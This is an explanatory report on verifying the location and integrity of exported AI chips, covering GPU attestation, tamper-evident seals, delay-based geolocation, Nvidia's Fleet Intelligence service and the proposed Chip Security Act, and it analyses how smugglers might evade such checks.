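The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say Nvidia's confidential computing uses the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its "trust anchor", so their attack also "breaks GPU attestation". If the CPU's protection fails, the hospital can no longer trust its driver, and the scans can be exposed even if the GPU's report is accurate.

The finding doesn't show that anyone can extract a GPU's fused key, so its effect depends on which claim a verifier wants to check.

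| Claim | Depends on the CPU's protection? |
|---|---|
| This is GPU 417 | No |
| GPU 417 has loaded this firmware | No |
| The driver in the virtual machine is genuine | Yes |
| The operator can't read the customer's data | Yes |
| An approved program inspected the training run in the virtual machine | Yes |

An export regulator mostly cares about the first two rows. On a B200 with confidential computing mode off, the GPU can sign a report without help from the CPU's protected environment. A treaty inspector who relies on a program inside the virtual machine has a bigger problem, because the inspected state has physical access to the server.

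Some flaws in the CPU's protection can be exploited without physical access. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies from 2022 to 2026 that found weaknesses in SEV-SNP or TDX, and write that fixing them requires timely updates. A verifier should therefore set a minimum version for the CPU's firmware as well as the GPU's.

### Raising the cost of cheating

Ansari argues that imperfect protection can still be useful. A laboratory may be able to break one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be too expensive even for a highly capable attacker.

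Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physical attack costs $20,000 per GPU, while finding a software flaw that works on every GPU costs $2 million once. For 100 GPUs, both methods cost $2 million. For 10,000 GPUs, the physical attack costs $200 million, while the software flaw still costs $2 million, or $200 per GPU. A secret project with $1 billion could afford the physical attack, but it would use a fifth of its budget. For export control, fixing software flaws quickly therefore matters more than stopping a laboratory that can break a few chips.

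The argument doesn't cover a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, because such a flaw could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. The argument also depends on how the regulator uses the keys. If the regulator accepted a report from any genuine GPU, an attacker with one extracted key could sign false reports for thousands of machines. A regulator with a list of keys would notice the same identity recurring.

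*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also supports starting with imperfect features. It finds that companies don't typically design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. It proposes using early versions in the meantime as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. It also recommends a public prize for finding flaws in today's AI chips, which would give regulators better evidence of how much the features can withstand.

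The harm from a broken security feature depends largely on whether the features supplement export controls or replace them. If the government keeps its controls and adds a weak check, it is roughly as well off as before when a smuggler breaks the check. But CNAS also hopes that secure chips will reduce the need for broad controls. If the government relaxed its controls first and smugglers then broke the chips, it would be worse off than before. Ansari warns that a false sense of security could delay better protection.

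### Where seals and inspections help

A device is tamper-evident if opening it leaves marks that the owner can't hide. Ansari compares tamper evidence to the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach, which is to try to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit.

They wouldn't have to check every GPU. Suppose that an operator has tampered with 50 of the 1,000 GPUs in a data center, and an inspector checks the seals on 60 chosen at random. Each choice has about a 95% chance of missing the tampered ones, so the chance that all 60 do is:

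0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the operator has tampered with only 10 GPUs, the chance falls to about 45%, but 10 GPUs are far less useful for training a large model.

This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and can recognize a forged seal. She should also check each GPU's identity by challenging its key, not by reading its label. Because the October 2025 finding concerns the server's CPU, a treaty that relied on confidential virtual machines would need seals on the whole server. Technicians regularly replace failed parts, so someone trusted by both sides would have to reseal the server after each repair.

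Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, but not for guarantees about how someone will use a chip in the future. Tamper-evident seals deter a state that wants to hide its cheating, but not one that has decided to leave a treaty, which can expel the inspectors and open every server. To guard against this, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone tries to open it. A diverted H100 would also need such an enclosure, since no inspector will visit the smuggler who has it.

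Neither Hopper nor Blackwell GPUs have this protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Adding enclosures to existing hardware could be faster, but they might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

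## Location verification: combining a signed reply with network delay

Delay-based location verification measures how long a GPU's signed reply to a challenge takes to arrive. If a cloud company in Malaysia forwards a regulator's challenge to a GPU in Shenzhen, the signed reply arrives later than it would from a GPU in Malaysia.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed the method for AI chips in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. A check could work like this:

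1. The landmark server generates a random number, starts a timer and sends the number to the operator's server.
2. The operator's server passes the number to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs the number with its attestation key.
4. The operator's server returns the signature.
5. The landmark server stops the timer, then checks the signature and the GPU's certificates.
6. It converts the time into a maximum distance.

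Only the landmark server's clock matters, so the operator gains nothing by changing the clock on its own machines. The random number prevents an early reply, because a GPU can't sign a number it hasn't received. An ordinary ping, a short test message that prompts a machine to reply, has predictable contents, so a dishonest operator could have its machine reply before the ping arrived and seem closer than it was. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) cites research in which attackers who could both add and remove delay faked a location to within a few tens of kilometres of their target.

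### From time to distance

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to cover the distance between the landmark server and the GPU twice, so:

maximum distance = 200 × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The times are in milliseconds and the distance is in kilometres. Processing time is the time the GPU and the operator's server take to produce the signature.

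Suppose that the landmark server is in Singapore and signing takes 1 millisecond. The company says its GPU is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but the regulator suspects that it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply arrives after 9 milliseconds:

200 × (9 − 1) ÷ 2 = 800 km

The GPU could be in Kuala Lumpur or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, but it can't be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least 27 milliseconds, 26 for the journey and 1 for signing.

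Now suppose that the reply takes 40 milliseconds:

200 × (40 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3,900 km

Both cities are within 3,900 km, so the GPU might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur with a congested connection. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. IAPS gives an average round-trip time of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A slow reply is therefore a good reason to check again, but it isn't enough to support an accusation.

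Because congestion can only add time, the regulator can repeat the measurement and use the fastest reply. An undated implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 measurements per landmark server. If only 30% of an honest company's replies were fast enough, and the delays were independent, the chance that all 20 would be too slow is:

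0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

In practice, congestion could slow all 20 at once, so the plan also recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip.

A single fast reply is enough to show that a GPU is not in China. To estimate where it is, the regulator needs several landmark servers. Each reply defines a circle on the map, and the GPU must be where all the circles overlap.

### Which speed to assume

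The formula usually gives a distance well above the true one. In an example from IAPS, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km, though the cities are about 400 km apart. For a chip in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka is 24.24 milliseconds, and the resulting circle, with a radius of 4,848 km, covers all of Japan and much of China.

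One way to shrink these circles is to assume a more typical signal speed. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, so a 6-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 100 km. But a signal in a straight fibre could travel 600 km and back in the same time. The implementation plan uses a more careful method, in which landmark servers time messages to one another and fit a curve that covers about 95% of the results.

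Either way, an operator with an unusually direct private cable could make a chip seem closer than it is. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written by GeoComply, which sells location technology, and an advocacy group, claims that this is physically impossible. That is true only if the regulator assumes the fastest possible signal. Radio and laser links can approach 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than light travels in ordinary fibre. At that speed, a round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds instead of 26, so the 9-millisecond reply would still rule Shenzhen out.

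IAPS considered this stricter limit and expected many chips to fail it, perhaps more than half, even when their owners had reported their locations truthfully. A regulator could still use the typical speed to help choose which sites to investigate, and clear a chip completely only if its reply also met the strict limit.

### Why signing time matters

Each millisecond of unexplained processing adds about 100 km of uncertainty, because a signal could travel an extra 100 km each way in that time. If the regulator subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing but the GPU needs only 1, a dishonest operator could keep the GPU about 400 km farther away than it appears. The regulator should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the GPU could sign.

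There seems to be no public measurement of how long a Hopper or Blackwell GPU takes to sign a challenge. The closest is in *EnclaveX* (2026), which reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 complete attestations of a server with an Intel CPU and an H200. That time also includes the CPU's report and the verifier's work. Measurements of other security hardware vary widely. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports 2.1 seconds for a signed report from an Intel security module in a desktop computer, while *ExclaveFL* (2024) reports less than 7 milliseconds for one from the security processor in an AMD CPU.

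| Operation | Time | Added uncertainty if unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Full attestation of an Intel CPU and an H200 | 1,161 milliseconds | About 116,000 km |
| Signed report from an Intel security module | 2,100 milliseconds | 210,000 km |
| Signed report from AMD's security processor | Under 7 milliseconds | Up to 700 km |

With the full H200 procedure, the possible area would cover the whole Earth. Subtracting the average time wouldn't solve the problem, because the times had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds, equivalent to about 3,100 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

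A location check doesn't need the full procedure, though. The GPU and the landmark server could first agree on a temporary key, with the GPU signing its part of the exchange before the timer starts. In the timed part, the GPU would only have to return a hash of the random number and the temporary key, which should take far less time than producing a full report. Nvidia would have to write firmware for this.

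The temporary key would also have to stay inside the GPU. If the operator's software could copy it, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign replies in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. To guard against this, the implementation plan allows the server's CPU to handle the exchange with the landmark server only by relaying messages that the GPU has signed.

US Representative Bill Foster describes a more precise arrangement in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted electronic module near the GPUs would send each one a challenge and have to receive a signed reply in under 10 microseconds. Over fibre, a reply that fast would mean the GPU is within 1 km of the module. This arrangement would require a module at or near every data center. No published test shows that a current Nvidia GPU can reply that quickly.

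### The H100 demonstration and later tests

The method has been demonstrated on H100s, but few details are public. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. This suggests that a regulator could rent landmark servers instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype a "rudimentary version" of the method. The prototype's accuracy and signing time don't appear to have been published.

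Advocates cite the H100 prototypes as proof that the method is feasible. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) but doesn't attribute this figure to a test. To achieve that accuracy with a single landmark server next to the chip, all unexplained delays would have to total less than 0.8 milliseconds. New firmware may make that achievable, but the H200 figures show that the existing attestation software falls far short.

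The network half of the method has better evidence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented a server with a B200 and timed its replies to RIPE Atlas probes, small devices that volunteers around the world host to measure the internet. One of the 169 probes that got a reply reported an impossibly short time for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the server within 79 km of it.

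The results were worse with fewer reference servers nearby. For a server with a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, the estimate was within 270 km of the claimed site. In another run with only 30 reference servers, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The researchers needed other evidence about the network to rule out Reykjavik for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia.

These replies came from the rented server, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, by measuring small differences in how quickly its processors reach different parts of its memory. They argue that this pattern prevents an operator from using a relay. But one full scan of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, far too long to be part of a distance measurement, so an operator could in principle answer the probes from one place and run the scan in another. No public test has yet combined a signed GPU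 reply with well-placed landmark servers.

Research on ordinary internet servers has reached similar accuracy. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports errors of under 100 km over much of the area it covered, and the implementation plan cites a European study that achieved the same with 80 landmark servers. That is easily enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a single millisecond of unexplained delay could make the two cities indistinguishable.

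### Other ways to locate a chip

| Method | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 metres | Easy to fake and unreliable indoors |
| Internet-address lookup | Depends on the database | A relay can hide the true address |
| Network delay | About 10–1,000 km | Slow or missing replies are inconclusive |
| On-site inspection | The exact building | Expensive, and the operator may show dummies |
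| Return request | Within a day or two's shipping | The owner has to remove a working GPU |

Satellite positioning is the most precise of the remote methods, but the receiver calculates its own position and the regulator has to trust the result. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200. Real signals also penetrate data center walls poorly. Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the implementation plan suggests using them as a supplement for sites near borders. The owner would have to install an antenna, and a determined operator might still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

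Looking up an internet address in a database that links addresses to places costs almost nothing and can catch a careless smuggler. A more careful one could send the traffic through a server in Malaysia so that the regulator saw a Malaysian address. That detour can't help the smuggler pass a delay check, because it makes the reply slower.

Physical inspection can find a chip that is switched off, but the inspector must be able to tell a real chip from a fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced smuggled servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Because the replicas didn't work, they couldn't have sent a signed reply to a challenge.

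Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen GPUs to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They think this would disrupt data centers very little, since operators already replace failed GPUs. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake GPU.

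They rate on-site inspections, return requests and delay measurement as highly effective, but only delay measurement as non-invasive. They would use it as a continuous first check and send inspectors if something looked wrong. This approach makes sense, but the high rating for delay measurement depends on signing performance that nobody has yet demonstrated publicly.

### Limits and the proponents' answers

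A GPU in a crate, a warehouse or a data center without an internet connection can't reply. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can't detect diversion during shipping, which is when much smuggling happens. The implementation plan would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. For permanently isolated sites, CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips. These measures are workable for honest owners, but they rely on inspection or trust instead of measurement.

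Relaying a challenge doesn't help the operator if the timed reply has to come from the GPU itself. A server in Kuala Lumpur can forward the challenge to a GPU in Shenzhen, but the round trip from Singapore still takes at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. Someone could defeat this check by extracting the GPU's key and putting a copy near the landmark server. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

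With too few landmark servers, even honest replies are too slow to be useful. Proponents would concentrate the servers near countries where smuggling is likely. IAPS estimated that several dozen would be enough for the whole world and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer reports 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which matches Avellar and Grunewald's range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is small compared with Nvidia's revenue from the chips.

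An attacker could also take over some of the landmark servers and report false times. In research that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the servers moved the estimated location by about 700 km. GeoComply's answer is to have the servers regularly measure the network delay between them, so that a false position or clock can be detected. The method in *BFT-PoLoc* is designed to give a usable result even when some servers report false times. Keeping the servers out of restricted countries would make it harder for an attacker to reach them physically.

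A reply shows only where the GPU was when it replied. GeoComply repeats a report by The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in other countries before someone dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. The obvious remedy is to check more often, which costs little once the software and servers exist. IAPS also suggests recording each chip's usual reply time, because a sudden change could mean that the chip has moved, although a new network route could also change the reply time.

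If the regulator checked every GPU once a week, a smuggler could ship one just after a check and have up to seven days before the next. At that next check, the GPU would reply too slowly or not at all, and investigators could use the date of its last fast reply to decide which week's shipping records to examine.

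## Fleet Intelligence and US export rules

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service, is the closest thing in use to such a regular check. Nvidia first offered it to help customers keep their machines running well. In November 2026 the company announced that specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States would have to use it, so that American auditors could check where the firms' chips were. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect when advanced AI chips sent abroad are diverted.

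### From the server to the dashboard

Nvidia explained the service in a technical post when it opened it to all customers. Suppose that the cloud company in Malaysia has 1,000 B200s:

1. The company installs an agent, a small background program, on each server.
2. The agent reads each GPU's temperature, power use, level of activity and errors, along with data about the server and its network.
3. It streams these readings, known as telemetry, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
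4. Once a day, or whenever the company asks, the agent collects a signed attestation report from each GPU and sends it to NRAS.
5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
6. The company sees the results on a dashboard in Nvidia's web portal and can download them as a report.

The agent is read-only, so it can collect data but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its own servers can't write to the chip either, according to a report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Fleet Intelligence therefore couldn't slow or stop one of the B200s if it turned up in Shenzhen.

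The agent is also open-source, so a customer can read the code to see what it collects. The customer can also save a sample of its output and inspect that. But the agent runs on the operator's server, so the operator can change the code to report false readings. A company has no reason to do this when it is only monitoring its own GPUs, but it might if it has to prove something to the US government.

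The GPU's signature limits what such a company could fake, but Fleet Intelligence collects signed reports only from Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If the company had H100s instead and sold 60 of them, a modified agent could keep sending serial numbers and plausible temperatures for the missing GPUs, because those reports don't need a signature from the chip. With B200s, the company would need 60 fresh signatures every day, which it could get only by forwarding the requests to a cooperative buyer. If the buyer refused, investigators would know to within a day when the GPUs had gone.

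This assumes that Nvidia's service chooses the random number in each challenge. If the agent chose it, the company could have each GPU sign a year's worth of reports before selling it. Nvidia's post doesn't cover this point, and an auditor should ask about it.

| Item in the record | Where it comes from | Could the operator fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a Blackwell GPU | The GPU's signature | Not without its key |
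| Identity of a Hopper GPU | Software on the server | Yes |
| Temperature, power and activity | Software on the server | Yes |
| Location | Not fully public | Probably, at least in part |

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could locate its chips. Nvidia then published a blog post about an "opt-in, customer-installed service", which it presented as a way to save energy and spot failing parts. In the post, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the technical post to 11 May.

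Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "non-US Neocloud providers" in an announcement published on 30 November 2026. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The service is meant to let these providers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

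The date of 30 November refers to the announcement, not a deadline. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the GPU models or explained what happens to a company that declines. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no penalty for declining.

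Nvidia can penalize the company by refusing to sell to it, as it has done with another customer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a no-sale list after it could not inspect some shipments. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Losing Nvidia as a supplier would seriously threaten a neocloud whose business depends on buying the next generation of GPUs, but it would matter much less to a company that planned to sell its chips once and disappear.

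As worded, the requirement also does not cover American companies' data centers abroad, or banks and universities that buy GPUs for their own use. A shell company that relabels crates and ships them on isn't a neocloud, and it never installs the chips, so it has no server on which to run the agent.

### How it establishes location

Public accounts of how Fleet Intelligence locates a GPU don't agree.

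| Source | Date | Account of the method |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed Nvidia official, to Reuters | December 2025 | Delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs |
| Nvidia's blog post | December 2025 | Groups of servers "enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations" |
| Nvidia's technical post | May 2026 | The same grouping, with no mention of delay |
| Nvidia's announcement | November 2026 | No method |

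Nvidia says location depends on network telemetry and system configuration data, not satellite positioning, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. That would fit either method, and the article gives no detail.

The official was describing software that Nvidia had not yet released. Nvidia may have later dropped the feature, or kept it and left it out of the post. The groups, which Nvidia calls compute zones, are the only location feature it has documented in the released product. The word "enrolled" suggests that the customer assigns each server to a zone during installation. If so, the location on the dashboard is basically what the customer reported. Nvidia can presumably compare that with the internet address the telemetry comes from, and perhaps with the delay. Until Nvidia publishes a method, a regulator should treat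 the location as a claim that Nvidia may or may not have checked.

Even if Nvidia does measure delay, the measurement's usefulness depends on what Nvidia times. A full attestation takes far too long for the daily integrity check to work well. The agent's ordinary messages would be faster, but the agent runs on the server's CPU, so the Malaysian company could keep a small server with the agent in Kuala Lumpur and pass only the signature requests to Shenzhen. The delay would then show the distance to the server in Kuala Lumpur, not to the GPUs in Shenzhen.

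The official compared the accuracy with that of "other internet-based services", which suggests that the location is accurate to the country or city. That is enough for Nvidia's commercial customers, who already know where their data centers are, and it would be enough to catch a careless smuggler. It is much weaker evidence of location than a timed reply signed by the GPU.

Because the agent is open-source, outside researchers could check whether it takes part in any timing measurements. They could not see how Nvidia's servers process the messages, so Nvidia would still have to publish the server side of the method.

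### What "over 100,000 GPUs" covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs "in the field". No outside party has checked this figure, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia has not published how many of its data-center GPUs are in use, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share Fleet Intelligence covers.

The share is very probably small. Suppose that Nvidia earns $50,000 per GPU, including network equipment. The real figure varies by product, but at that price its latest quarter's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue corresponds to:

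$107.6 billion ÷ $50,000 ≈ 2.2 million GPUs

The 100,000 would then be less than 5% of one quarter's sales. Nvidia's technical post mentions a fleet of "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in its own cloud service, more than Fleet Intelligence covers for customers. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

Nvidia also hasn't broken the figure down by GPU generation or country. Hopper GPUs in the service don't sign anything, so the total doesn't show how many GPUs do. An American company that monitors 50,000 GPUs in Texas would also add to the total without giving BIS any information about diversion. Until the requirement takes effect, the 100,000 includes only GPUs whose owners chose to install the agent, and smugglers are unlikely to be among those owners.

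### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require this kind of check, though not necessarily this tool. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

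The definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and one of its examples is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among them, and could require timed, signed replies from every GPU or accept an inspector's visit and a list of serial numbers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Fleet Intelligence could plausibly count as inventory monitoring even if Nvidia never measures response delays.

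The March wording requires Commerce to use techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Nvidia may still not support signed reports from an H100 or H200 outside confidential computing mode on that date, so Commerce might have to accept audits for Hopper GPUs. The duty also applies when a chip moves. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 would seem to fall outside it until someone re-exports or transfers the chip, and a smuggler who does so won't comply with the duty.

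Rehman, who has no legal training, makes a good objection to the word "periodic". If the company knows the auditor comes every January, it can bring chips back, or borrow some, for the visit. For this reason, nuclear inspectors also make some visits at random or at short notice. The wording doesn't forbid surprise audits, so Commerce could provide for them in its own rules. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than in the 2025 version, but Commerce could act sooner.

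An earlier text of the Act, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, states that nothing in the Act requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A GPU that failed its check would keep working. The exporter would have to notify the authorities if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and enforcement would then depend on officials finding the chip or punishing the company that let it be diverted.

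### The defence bill and the Senate hearing

The Act's supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for about half a century, so measures attached to it usually become law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and negotiators then had to merge the two.

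On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Chip Security Act in the merged bill. Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who said that this was the last approval the negotiators needed, that the Act had changed little, and that the text could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the bill and the president to sign it. If he signs in late December 2026 and the March deadline survives, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to impose the requirement.

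The Act could still be dropped from the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a different chip measure from that year's bill. This time the politics are less favourable to the company. Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, told Scott at the hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

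Huang maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly broken export law and that the chips went missing among its "customers' customers' customer". His prepared testimony listed Fleet Intelligence among the company's safeguards, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. But if chips typically disappear three sales down the chain, a rule for neoclouds covers only the chips that end up with one. A registry that recorded each resale would more directly address the problem Huang described.

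### Can it be done, and at what price?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting by the Argentine news site Infobae.

But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said that in private technical talks Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed that the company could do what the Act would require, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill and his account has no public confirmation, but it is believable because CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since told customers to use a tool that it says can verify location.

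So the claim that the job can't be done is now hard to defend. It is still fair to call the technology untested, because nobody has published a test of what Fleet Intelligence would report if an operator tried to deceive it. Trade groups want validation at global scale before any mandate, and CAIS Action Fund replies that a technology can't be validated at that scale until somebody deploys it. The neocloud requirement could settle part of this argument. Nvidia already visits customers' sites, so it could compare what its staff find there with what the dashboard showed the day before, and publish the error rate.

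The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest of the options under the Act, according to Infobae. This is plausible, since an auditor has to travel to each site, while a landmark server can check thousands of chips. CSET estimated that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relayed a summary by Tech Times. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centers reliably, but it is enough to tell whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Tech Times adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. This risk is serious if the buyer is a state.

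The sides also disagree about whether chip diversion is serious enough to justify tracking. In October 2026 Nvidia said that the known diversion was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already had. Even if that is true, the estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, would be large in absolute terms. Supporters add that verification could increase legal sales, because a government that can't tell which chips stay put mainly has to restrict whole regions, which denies access to honest buyers there. Two other trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, fear that tracking would instead make American chips less attractive than foreign ones.

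Some critics worry about privacy and compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. CAIS Action Fund reports this comparison and rejects it, saying that a location check has no access to the user's data. This is true of a check that returns only a signed random number and a time, because neither shows what the GPU is computing.

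Fleet Intelligence collects far more than that, including power use and activity levels. CAIS Action Fund itself notes that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A neocloud that installs the agent to satisfy BIS therefore also sends Nvidia a running record of how busy its customers are. Nvidia's 2025 post described the telemetry as "customizable", so a neocloud may be able to withhold some of it, but Nvidia hasn't said which readings are compulsory under the new requirement or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

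Foreign governments have a similar worry. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors after American politicians called for location verification. Nvidia denies that any exist. A separate agent that sent only the GPU's identity and its timed reply would be easier to justify than one that also reports each chip's temperature.

### Why location doesn't settle who uses a chip

A developer in Shanghai can rent the Malaysian company's 1,000 B200s, send data to them over the internet and download the finished model, all without smuggling any chips. Every GPU stays at the location listed in its export papers, signs its daily report and passes any delay check, and the dashboard correctly shows Malaysia.

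At the Senate Banking Committee hearing where Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (transcript in Hendrix, 2026).

The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, according to the news agency IANS, and TecnoAndroid reports that it took effect on 19 November. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Licensing lets officials ask who will use the chips while they can still easily refuse the export.

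Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would explicitly authorize it. The rule's current legal basis may therefore be open to challenge. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure that Scott approved for the defence bill, also has provisions against remote use by Chinese AI firms.

The rule adds work for honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a whole new layer of compliance. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval. Such a promise might help, but of the things officials ask about, the tool would show only where the chips are.

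Officials have to rely mainly on the cloud company to learn who uses its GPUs, because a GPU's attestation report contains nothing about the customer. Even in confidential computing mode, the cloud company knows whose account pays the bill, and it can check that customer's identity and owners, as a bank does. A developer in Shanghai could try to avoid this check by renting through a shell company in Singapore, much as a smuggler buys GPUs through one in Malaysia.

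## Running licences and remote disabling

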